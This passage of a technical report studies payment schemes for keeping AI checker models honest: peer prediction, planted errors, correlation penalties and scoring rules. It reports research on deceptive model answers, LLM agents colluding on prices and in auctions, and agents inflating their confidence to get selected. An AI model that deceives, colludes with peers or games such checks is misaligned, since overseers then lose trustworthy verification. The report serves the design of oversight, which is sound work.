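which is positive if the two answers occur together more often than chance would produce. Suppose the checkers can find a certificate valid, unclear or expired, and that these verdicts make up 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the total. In this invented example, the correlations are as follows.

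| | Peer: valid | Peer: unclear | Peer: expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | +0.14 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Unclear | −0.06 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Expired | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.05 |

If Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays only for identical verdicts, honest checkers earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.22. But they could agree to say "expired" whenever they see "unclear" or "expired". They would then earn the four entries in the bottom right corner plus the 0.14 for "valid", a total of 0.28. So the rule works reliably only if one checker seeing a verdict makes another checker less likely than usual to see any different verdict. Shnayder and colleagues tested this condition on 325,523 grades that students gave one another in online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more.

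Their alternative, the correlated agreement mechanism, counts two verdicts as a match whenever their correlation is positive. Honest checkers then earn 0.28 too, so they gain nothing by merging verdicts. Under this mechanism, no other behaviour pays more than honesty, and anyone who reports without looking earns strictly less, a property Shnayder and colleagues call informed truthfulness. The designer needs to know only which correlations are positive, and can estimate this from the reports if there are enough tasks. The number of tasks required grows with the cube of the number of possible verdicts.

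The mechanism doesn't always make honesty strictly better than every lie. In the example, the rows for "unclear" and "expired" have the same pattern of signs, so a checker that calls every unclear certificate expired loses nothing, even though the department might care a great deal about the difference. Shnayder and colleagues prove that for some patterns of correlation, no scheme of this kind can make honesty strictly best.

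Like the proofs about validators, all these designs assume that participants care only about maximising their expected payment. Shnayder and colleagues say the payments could be points instead of money.

### Agreeing about something else

Checkers can also agree on something that has nothing to do with defects. Suppose 26 per cent of the files are scanned images, which both checkers can recognise at a glance. If they say "defect" for every scan and "pass" for everything else, they always agree, and their shared answer varies from claim to claim, as honest answers would. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, they earn 0.385 per claim, nearly six times as much as honest checkers. When payments are divided by frequency, they earn 2, compared with 1.17 for honest checkers.

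Shared mistakes have the same effect, even if nobody is trying to cheat. Two checkers that make identical errors also earn 0.385 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, although the second adds no information. The department would therefore pay the most for the least useful pair of checkers. How often separately trained models make the same mistakes is an empirical question.

According to Shnayder and colleagues, Gao and others pointed out in 2016 that participants might coordinate on an unintended signal, and suggested checking a random fraction of the reports against the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh had rejected random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. Whether they are too wasteful depends on how much work it takes to establish the truth, which is a lot if an expert has to regrade every sampled essay but little if the department planted the error itself.

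### Payments from a linear program

The capture-the-flag mechanism of Zhao and colleagues adds planted errors ("flags") to peer prediction, which otherwise works badly when cheating is very rare. If peer prediction divides the payment for a match by the report's frequency, and only one report in a million is "cheating", a match on "cheating" is worth a million times the basic payment. A small error in the estimated frequency then changes the payment greatly. With planted errors, the designer chooses how often they occur. The mechanism pays verifiers based only on comparisons between their reports, because a blockchain may have nobody whom everyone trusts to judge the verdicts.

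It finds the payments with a linear program, which is a problem of minimising a quantity subject to conditions that contain only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns. Let $B_{xz}$ be the probability that the peer sees $z$ when a verifier sees $x$, and let $T_{yz}$ be the payment for reporting $y$ when the peer reports $z$. The designer calculates $B$ from the planting rates, on the assumption that nobody cheats. A verifier that sees $x$ and reports $y$ then expects

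$$W_{xy}=\sum_z B_{xz}\,T_{yz}.$$

If $c(x)$ is the cost of a check that finds $x$, the program looks for payments that satisfy three conditions with a safety margin $\delta$:

- Honest reports earn more than the check costs: $W_{xx}\ge c(x)+\delta$.
- False reports after a check earn less than it costs: $W_{xy}\le c(x)-\delta$ for every $y\ne x$.
- Reports without a check lose money: $\sum_z P(z)\,T_{yz}\le-\delta$ for every $y$.

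The program minimizes the largest reward or fine, $N$, among payments that satisfy these conditions. Zhao and colleagues prove that a solution exists if no observation's forecast about the peer is a combination of the other observations' forecasts, and if verifiers never mistake honest work for cheating.

The two checkers with 80 per cent accuracy can serve as an example. Suppose a check costs 20 cents, the 10 per cent defect rate includes planted errors, and the margin is zero.

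| | Peer says "pass" | Peer says "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Checker says "pass" | +\$1.19 | −\$3.38 |
| Checker says "defect" | −\$0.42 | +\$1.19 |

An honest checker earns 20 cents on average, whichever verdict it reaches, while one that reports without checking earns nothing on average. The large fine for an unmatched "pass" makes it unprofitable to skip the check.

### How much can go wrong before honesty stops paying?

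Zhao and colleagues calculate the payments for their training-run example, in which each verifier re-runs half of the stages. Half of all stages contain one of two kinds of planted error. With a margin of 0.2, the largest payment is 7.4 times the cost of re-running one stage.

| What the verifier does | Net payoff from honesty | Net payoff from the best false or blind report |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and finds nothing | +0.22 | −1.20 |
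| Checks and finds a planted error | +0.47 | −0.20 |
| Checks and finds cheating | +0.20 | −2.83 |
| Doesn't check | – | −0.20 |

With $n$ verifiers, each receives the average payment from its comparisons with all the others. One malicious verifier can change this average by at most $2N/(n-1)$, so honesty remains the best policy for everyone else as long as the number of malicious verifiers is no more than

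$$\frac{\delta}{2N}(n-1).$$

In the example, this is one in 74 of the other verifiers, or about 1.4 per cent, so the guarantee covers a single malicious verifier only if there are at least 75 verifiers in total. A larger margin would allow for more malicious verifiers, but only up to a ceiling, because the payments have to grow with the margin.

A pipeline is unlikely to have 75 checkers. Suppose it has three, and one of them always reports the first kind of planted error. If a second checker knows this and finds no error, it expects to lose 3.3 by reporting honestly and to gain 2.7 by reporting the same planted error. With so few checkers, one faulty model can make lying profitable for the others.

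The margin also protects against wrong priors. A wrong assumption about the distribution of peers' reports has the same effect as some peers lying, so beliefs about a peer's report can also be off by about 1.4 percentage points. The general theorem allows much smaller mistakes in the assumed rates of cheating and planted errors, less than a tenth of a percentage point in this example, because it covers the worst case. When Zhao and colleagues calculated the payoffs directly, honesty remained the best strategy as long as less than 4.5 per cent of the work was dishonest.

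The results on collusion are weaker. A group small enough to satisfy the same limit can't gain by lying if each member relies only on its own observation. If the members share what they see, one can do the check and the rest can copy its report. Even when checking takes little effort, they gain by agreeing on one report when their observations differ. Zhao and colleagues prove that no scheme that compares reports in pairs and favours agreement can prevent this. They consider this collusion fairly harmless because at least one member has done the check. It does more harm when a department counts three matching verdicts as three separate checks.

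All these guarantees also assume that most verifiers are honest to begin with. If every verifier in the example reports "nothing found" without checking, each earns 2.10 per stage, compared with 0.28 after costs when all are honest. If only one verifier checked, it would lose money by reporting the planted errors it found, because nobody else would report them. The capture-the-flag mechanism therefore also has a lazy equilibrium, in which nobody checks. It avoids the verifier's dilemma by making honesty an equilibrium, but its payments don't lead verifiers there if they start from the lazy one.

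The department can avoid this by fining every checker that passes an altered claim, whatever the others reported. Comparing the checkers' reports is then useful mainly for claims the department didn't alter.

### Peer prediction with language models

The schemes so far compare verdicts from a short list. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend the idea to free text, and use language models both to write the answers and to compare them. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer (the target, $A_t$) is, first by itself and then after reading another participant's answer (the source, $A_s$). The source scores

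$$\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr(A_t).$$

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 1 to 4 per cent, the source scores $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Every participant takes each role in turn. The expert needs no answer key and can be much weaker than the participants.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if all the models share a prior, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff. Since separately trained models are unlikely to share a prior, they also prove an approximate version: if the models' priors are independent draws from the same population, no model can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying, provided there are enough participants and experts. The number needed depends on how much the priors differ and on the number of possible answers. With moderate values (four possible answers, a total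 of 2 for the two constants that measure variation in beliefs, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence), the formula requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the theorem can't be used to support its results.

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs of answers from four copies of the model, one of which was instructed to deceive. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, this training restored most of the lost accuracy. It restored more than training on a judge model's direct ratings of the answers did, even when the judge had 7 billion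 parameters.

A weaker expert can also detect deception better than a stronger one. When participants were 5 to 20 times the size of a judge, the judge's ratings identified the deceptive ones less well than random guessing, but peer prediction still worked when participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. Honest testimony helps a weak juror much more, and false testimony does much more damage, because a capable juror can work out most of the answer without it.

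The results vary widely between pairs of models. Qiu and colleagues had expert models score an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of one 3-billion-parameter model higher on 80 per cent of questions. The figure was 53 per cent, barely better than chance, when a 7-billion-parameter expert scored two copies of itself, and 44 per cent in another pairing.

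Detecting deception is easier than detecting mistakes. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters, −0.04 with one of 3 billion and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are always low, and that averages over whole fields correlate better, at 0.50. That explains the small figures but not the negative ones, which mean that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones with the two larger experts.

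The correlation between a field's average score and its average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Whether a supplier's certificate is still valid is a question of fact that takes little reasoning, so the department shouldn't expect the mathematics results to carry over.

Qiu and colleagues also varied how many of four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Before relying on such scores, the department could try several experts on a small set of questions whose answers it already knows, which is how Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing one.

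## Are independently trained models independent enough?

The calculations for the department's two checkers assumed that their errors are independent given the truth and that they don't coordinate on anything other than the truth. Buying the checkers from different developers may not be enough to ensure this, because developers train on much of the same public text with similar methods, and some models descend from the same base model.

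### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the useful evidence about their independence comes from questions they both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer on such multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

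Common ancestry explains only part of this. On HuggingFace, two models shared 6.6 percentage points more of their errors if they had the same developer and 7.6 points more if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than a common developer, which added only 2.2 points. A model one standard deviation more accurate shared about 5.5 points more of its errors with an average model.

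Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity as

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, weighted by the probability each gives to its answers, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Independent models score 0. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend.

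Similarity between the analyst and a checker also matters. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. In one test, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model did better on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51 against 41 per cent).

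### How many opinions a panel contains

If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their average error rate varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. However many judges join the panel, this number cannot exceed $1/\rho$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured copies of the same model answering forecasting questions.

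| Panel | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Ten copies of one model (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture*) | 0.68 | 1.4 |

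(Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Frontier models are the most capable ones.)

Three leading models from competing companies therefore gave about as much independent evidence as ten copies of a single model. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Human annotators did much better and were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges by the same measure. But that comparison is biased in the humans' favour, because the answer key was the majority vote of 100 people, so the human majority could never be wrong.

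Mistakes in the answer key can also make accurate models look more alike than they are. The three leading models had error rates of about 8 per cent. If 4 per cent of the answers in the key were wrong and the models' own errors were independent, the measured correlation would still be about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 per cent of the labels hardly affected the result for the small models. However, those models make so many errors that bad labels matter less.

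Bad labels are unlikely to explain all of the correlation. On a second dataset, where the same three models were right only 71 per cent of the time, their errors had a correlation of 0.60. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) audited the answer key for a set of numerical estimation questions and concluded that label errors were not the main source of the shared error. The correlation between models was still about 0.65 after an adjustment to limit the influence of extreme questions.

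Other measures exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. All the models are scored against the same outcomes, which raises the correlation. The errors of two forecasters who always said 50 per cent would have a correlation of 1, even if the forecasters had nothing else in common.

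The cause of the similarity is less clear. *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference between models of the same family and others, and Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture* attributes the similarity to training on human preferences. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

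### What shared errors do to the payments

Suppose half of the claims contain a defect and each checker is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68$ per cent of claims, and a verdict they agree on is right 94 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 13 per cent of claims instead of 4. They agree on 86 per cent of claims, but a verdict they agree on is right only 85 per cent of the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which deducts the agreement expected by chance, the department would pay each checker 0.36 per claim instead of 0.18, even though their agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is right.

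Honest reporting is still an equilibrium in this example, because a checker that sees a defect has even more reason to expect that its peer saw one. Honest reporting may no longer be an equilibrium if a checker can tell that it has avoided a common mistake. For example, a certificate might show its issue date where most show the expiry date. A checker that notices this but expects its peer to miss it earns more by repeating the peer's mistake.

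Independently trained models do make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Paying these models for agreement would often have rewarded them for giving the same wrong answer.

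### Agreeing on a surface cue

Checkers can also base their reports on a shared cue, as with the scanned files, even if they sometimes read it differently. Suppose they can tell at a glance whether a file looks tidy. Half of the files do, tidiness is unrelated to defects, and the two checkers agree on whether a file is tidy 95 per cent of the time. They could report "pass" for every file they judge tidy and "defect" for every other file.

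| Payment rule | Both report what they find | Both report the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each match | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 1 for each match, minus chance agreement | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Match divided by the report's frequency | 1.36 | 1.90 |

All three rules pay more for the cue, even before counting the effort it saves.

A checker wouldn't switch to the cue if all its peers were honest, because it would then match them only 50 per cent of the time. But suppose each checker is compared with a random peer, and a share $q$ of the peers already use the cue. Under the first rule, using it pays better when

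$$0.95q+0.5(1-q)>0.5q+0.68(1-q),$$

which is true once $q$ exceeds about 29 per cent. The threshold is lower if honest checking costs anything. Models with similar training might pass it without any agreement between them, if they have learned to rely on the same cue.

### Occasional checks against the truth

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that no scheme can rule this problem out in every setting if it relies only on participants' reports and doesn't know in advance how their observations are distributed. If an observation that takes effort and a cue that takes none have exactly the same statistical pattern across participants, the scheme has to pay the same for reports of either, so everyone is better off using the cue.

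They also study a simpler alternative. With probability $p$, a trusted evaluator examines the item and the participant's pay depends on agreement with that evaluator. Otherwise the participant gets a fixed amount. If an honest report earns $y_h$ on average when checked, the best report without effort earns $y_l$, and effort costs $c$, honesty pays when

$$p\ge\frac{c}{y_h-y_l}.$$

Suppose the department pays \$10 for matching a trusted verdict, and an honest check costs 20 cents. Honest checkers match the truth 80 per cent of the time and the tidiness cue matches it 50 per cent of the time, so the department has to verify at least 6.7 per cent of claims to make honest checking worthwhile. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, because no checker's pay depends on what the others report.

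If the department also pays \$1 when the checkers agree on a claim it doesn't verify, it would have to verify at least 14.4 per cent of claims for honesty to earn them as much as joint use of the cue. Peer prediction makes things worse here because it rewards joint use of the cue on every unverified claim.

Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks required if, without any checks or effort costs, using the cue is an equilibrium and pays everyone more than honesty does. They compare making honesty a dominant strategy with making it the equilibrium that pays everyone best. If the department only wanted honesty to be one possible equilibrium, peer prediction might need no checks at all. The result also doesn't account for the money paid to participants, which matters more to a department than to a teacher handing out grades.

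Planted errors give the department trusted answers at little cost, so it can usually base payment on those answers alone. The checkers would then earn nothing for agreeing with each other, so they would have no reason to look for a shared cue unless it also identified the planted errors.

### Coordination in markets and auctions

Some experiments test whether language models also coordinate in ways that raise their joint profit. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes one by Fish and colleagues, in which models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although they couldn't communicate and had been told nothing about coordination. Their written plans included concerns about price wars, and seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how much they colluded.

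In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), both buyers and sellers were language models. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other, and they colluded sooner and more strongly under pressure to make more profit. That pressure makes the collusion less spontaneous than in Fish and colleagues' study, though it isn't an instruction to collude. Groups with different models weren't always less prone to collusion than groups with one model.

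Experiments that instruct models to misbehave don't show how often models would do so by themselves. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture*, for example, the malicious traders were prompted to bet against the truth, so the results show how a market copes with such traders.

Unlike sellers, who can respond to each other's prices, the checkers can't respond to each other's verdicts if the department hides them. The auction results suggest that hiding the verdicts would help, although it does nothing about shared errors or cues. Telling the checkers not to collude may not be enough. *Who Leads and Who Collects* mentions a study in which prohibiting collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it, but an enforcement mechanism did. An outsider could also still bribe the checkers, as with validators.

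### Penalties for failing together

A large staking company may run thousands of validators on the same software, and the protocol can't tell that they belong together. That is why the slashing penalty on day 18 grows with the stake slashed around the same time. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, a validator with stake $B$ then loses

$$\min\left(B,\frac{3SB}{T}\right),$$

where $S$ is the stake slashed within 18 days on either side and $T$ is the total stake. If a sixth of all stake is slashed, a validator with 32 ether loses 16 ether. If a third is slashed, it loses everything.

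*Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, a post on the Ethereum Research forum, proposes extending this idea to ordinary failures such as missed attestations, even accidental ones. It argues that a large operator's mistakes tend to affect all its validators at once, even if it has split its stake among many accounts.

dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7716*, turn this into a formal proposal. If the share of stake offline exceeds its recent average by $m$, the penalty for a missed target vote is multiplied by

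$$\min(1+765m,\;256).$$

When an extra 10 per cent of stake goes offline, the factor starts at about 78. A validator that is offline for 24 hours during such an outage would lose 3.6 weeks of rewards, about 21 times as much as now. The factor falls as the other validators recover or the average catches up, so operators who take longer to fix the problem don't pay much more. The protocol would destroy the money, because giving it to validators who stayed online would reward anyone who could knock a competitor offline.

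Ethereum hasn't adopted the proposal. The Ethereum Foundation's *The Hegotá EIP Opinion Post and Tier List* (2026) gave it an average grade of 0.83 out of 4 in September. The post recommended leaving it out of Hegotá, an upgrade planned for after Glamsterdam, because it added complexity and wasn't a priority. By mid-November, the official list for the upgrade, *EIP-8081* by Beiko, Stokes and colleagues (2025), had it under "Declined for Inclusion". A validator still pays the same penalty for a missed vote whether it fails alone or with many others, unless a third of the stake is offline.

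### Would such penalties work for models?

Correlation penalties deliberately cover accidents, so they could apply even when models fail together unintentionally. But dapplion and colleagues apply the larger penalty only to validators that fail to vote in time. Validators that vote on time for the wrong target pay the normal penalty, partly to protect operators whose software is right when most of the network's is wrong. The proposal exempts shared wrong answers from the larger penalty, and those are what the department is worried about.

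The department couldn't penalise them fairly either without knowing the truth. Three matching reports of a defect may result from a shared mistake or from an obvious defect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to detect.

Planted errors solve this part of the problem. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 per cent of planted errors. The department fines a checker \$10 for missing an error that the other catches and \$30 for missing one that the other also misses. Each checker then pays an average of \$2.80 per planted error if their misses are independent, and \$4.59 if their misses have a correlation of 0.56.

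A staking company can respond to such a difference by moving some of its validators to other software. A checker with fixed weights can't make itself less like the other checker, so the fine can only help if it affects someone who trains or chooses the models. Since the department chooses the pair, it could instead skip the fine, count how often each possible pair misses the same planted error, and use those counts to choose.

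The two judges least likely to be wrong together may include a much weaker model. Hossain and colleagues tested six frontier judges, which were wrong 11 per cent of the time on average, and five open-weight judges, which were wrong 34 per cent of the time. The error correlation was 0.44 between two frontier judges, but only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. These averages imply that two frontier judges are both wrong in about 5.5 per cent of cases, and a mixed pair in about 4.8 per cent. But the mixed pair would disagree in 35 per cent of cases instead of 11 per cent, and somebody would have to settle each disagreement.

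## What payment keeps a report honest when it steers the pipeline?

So far, the reports the department pays for have affected only the payment. In a working pipeline, a report also determines what happens next. If the department buys claims from several analysts and passes only those reported with the most confidence to its checkers, an analyst can get more of its work used by overstating its confidence.

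### Why a proper scoring rule works when nothing else is at stake

Suppose an analyst believes that its claim is right with probability $q$ and reports the probability $r$. The department later learns whether the claim was right ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$) and pays the Brier score, $S(r,y)=1-(r-y)^2$. The analyst's expected payment is

$$q\big[1-(1-r)^2\big]+(1-q)\big[1-r^2\big]=1-q(1-q)-(r-q)^2.$$

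Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when $r=q$. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that reporting one's actual belief earns more in expectation than any other report. Misstating the belief by $d$ lowers the expected score by $d^2$, or by $\eta d^2$ if the department multiplies the score by $\eta$. If the score pays up to \$1, an analyst that is 60 per cent sure expects 76 cents for reporting 60 per cent and 75 cents for reporting 70 per cent.

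*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) restates a general result about proper scoring rules. Under any such rule, an honest forecaster's expected earnings, plotted against its belief, form a convex curve. Each possible report corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve where the belief equals the report. A forecaster that misreports expects to earn the value of that report's line at its true belief, which is never above the curve. For the Brier score, the curve is $1-q+q^2$, where $q$ is the forecaster's belief.

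### When the report decides whose work is used

Now suppose that having its claim used is worth $b$ to the analyst, perhaps because the department sends more work to analysts whose claims it uses. If an honest report would fall just short of the cutoff and adding $d$ would clear it, exaggeration gains $b$ and costs $\eta d^2$. It pays whenever

$$b>\eta d^2.$$

With $\eta=1$, $d=0.1$ and $b=0.05$, the analyst gives up 1 cent of score to gain 5 cents. It would profit from any exaggeration smaller than $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22, if the exaggeration got it selected.

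A larger $\eta$ narrows this range but can't eliminate it. The department could stop an exaggeration of 0.1 by raising $\eta$ to 5, but stopping one of 0.01 would take an $\eta$ of 500. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every finite $\eta$, there are cases close enough to the cutoff that an honest report isn't the agent's best choice. This is because the agent gets the whole benefit as soon as its report reaches the cutoff, while a small lie costs it close to nothing.

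Selecting agents by the quality they claim can give worse results than picking at random. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) simulates ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95, three of which overstate their quality by 0.35 to 0.45. A router that always picked the highest claim got work with an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for picking at random and 0.95 for picking by true quality. In this simulation, the three exaggerators make the highest claims, so the router never picks anyone else. Milder exaggeration would do less harm.

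### Deducting the benefit

Boutilier's solution is to work out what the forecaster gains from the decision and subtract it from the payment. His example is a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. Let $\pi(r)$ be the decision that follows a report of $r$, and $b(\pi(r),y)$ the forecaster's benefit from that decision when the outcome is $y$. The mayor pays

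$$C(r,y)=S(r,y)-b(\pi(r),y).$$

The forecaster's payment and benefit add up to exactly $S(r,y)$, so honesty is strictly best if $S$ is strictly proper. Conversely, Boutilier proves that if a payment makes honesty strictly best, then payment and benefit together form a strictly proper score, so the payment must be such a score minus the benefit.

The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance where the mayor's threshold lies, as long as it can check afterwards what she decided. Keeping the threshold secret without deducting the benefit only weakens the temptation to misreport, because a forecaster with a good guess of the threshold will still misreport near it. The mayor could also remove the jump by deciding at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with the report, but she would then sometimes have to take the worse option.

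The payment must also make the forecaster willing to take part. A forecaster who expects the mayor to book the hall anyway would rather say nothing and keep the benefit of the booking. To prevent this, honest forecasting must earn at least as much as the forecaster could expect from its favourite decision. That gets expensive when the forecaster and the decision-maker want opposite things, and Boutilier recommends choosing experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests already match the decision-maker's.

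The rule also requires the mayor to know the benefit. If she knows it only to within a range of width $\delta$, the forecaster can gain up to $2\delta$ by misreporting, or up to $\delta$ if she always uses the same point in the range, such as the bottom. In the second case, with a Brier score and $\eta=1$, a range of 1 cent allows misreports of up to $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$. Boutilier shows that this bound on misreports also limits the harm, because a misreport matters only if it crosses the mayor's threshold, where she is almost indifferent between park and hall. She can also use a score that penalizes errors more steeply near that threshold.

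### The audited pivot scoring mechanism

The mechanism of Zhou and colleagues adds a charge for displacing other agents. It works like this:

1. Each agent produces a piece of work, and only then reports the probability $r_i$ that the work is relevant.
2. The platform ranks the reports and uses the top $K$. A position has a value $x_i$, which is 1 for first place and about 0.63 for second in the experiments, and 0 for agents that miss out.
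3. The platform audits each piece of work with probability $\varepsilon_i$, whether or not it used the work, to learn if it really was relevant ($y_i=1$) or not ($y_i=0$). It fixes $\varepsilon_i$ before it sees the reports.
4. It deducts the benefit $b_i$ of being selected, as Boutilier would.
5. It charges each agent for the value that the others lose because of its presence.
6. If it audited the agent's work, it pays for the work's actual value and for the accuracy of the report, both divided by $\varepsilon_i$ to make up for the times when it didn't look.

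The payment is

$$T_i=-b_i-p_i+\frac{z_i}{\varepsilon_i}\big[x_i y_i+\eta S(r_i,y_i)\big],$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if there was an audit and 0 if not. The charge $p_i$ is the total reported value the others could have had without agent $i$, minus what they have with it.

This is the Clarke version of a Groves payment, a family of payments from the 1970s that make each participant's earnings rise and fall with everybody's total. The second-price auction is the simplest case. The winner pays 65 for the painting because it was worth that much to the bidder who would otherwise have won it.

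If the analyst that is 60 per cent sure competes for one place with a rival that has reported 65 per cent, the benefit of selection is again 5 cents.

| Payment rule | Expected total if it says 60 per cent | Expected total if it says 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | \$0.76 | \$0.80 |
| Brier score, benefit deducted | \$0.76 | \$0.75 |
| Audited pivot scoring | \$0.76 | \$0.70 |

In the last row, the exaggerating analyst is charged 65 cents, the reported value of the work it displaces, but its own work is worth only 60 cents on average. It loses the 5-cent difference as well as the 1 cent of score.

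Zhou and colleagues prove that an honest report is uniquely best in expectation, whatever the other agents report, and that misstating a belief by $d$ costs the agent at least $\eta d^2$. Leaving aside the Brier score, an agent with belief $q_i$ expects $x_iq_i+\sum_{j\ne i}x_jr_j$ minus an amount it can't influence. The platform chooses the ranking that maximises the same sum with $r_i$ in place of $q_i$, so an agent that reports $q_i$ gets the ranking that is best for it. Other reports may lead to the same ranking, but the Brier score pays the most in expectation for the true one.

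Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy here, which is a stronger result than the equilibria of peer prediction but requires more conditions. Agents must be risk-neutral and care only about the current round, and the platform must control the benefit of selection and know its exact size. The work must be fixed before anyone reports, so the theorem doesn't rule out an analyst choosing a safe and useless claim, such as "the certificate has an expiry date". The theorem also assumes that there is no collusion and that agents have no outside benefits. If the analyst gains from the department keeping this particular supplier, the deduction doesn't account for that gain.

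### What language models reported

Zhou and colleagues tested the mechanism with groups of six agents that competed for two places on 200 web-search queries. Each group had two agents running Qwen3-8B, two running Qwen3-4B (both small open-weight models), and two running the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Before hearing about any payment, each agent stated its confidence in what it had found, and the researchers treated this as its true belief.

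They then described a payment rule and asked the models for a final confidence, without helping with the arithmetic. Each condition produced 1,200 reports.

| What the model was told | Average change in confidence | Agents below the cutoff that moved above it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about payment | 0 (baseline) | 0% |
| Selection brings a benefit | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same, plus a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

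The Brier score removed two-thirds of the inflation, but half the agents that could gain by crossing the cutoff still crossed it, as the inequality would predict. Even without incentives, stated confidence moved up or down by an average of 0.185 when the researchers asked again, so the "true beliefs" in this experiment are rough. The researchers didn't test either of the compensated payments without help, so there is no evidence that a model would respond to the full mechanism from a description alone.

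In a second experiment, each model could call a calculator that listed the expected payoff of every allowed report, based on the model's earlier confidence. The calculator didn't mark the best one, and the model still chose what to report.

| | Brier score only | Benefit deducted | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from earlier confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents that moved above the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
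| Queries with the same selection as honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Reports with the highest listed payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |
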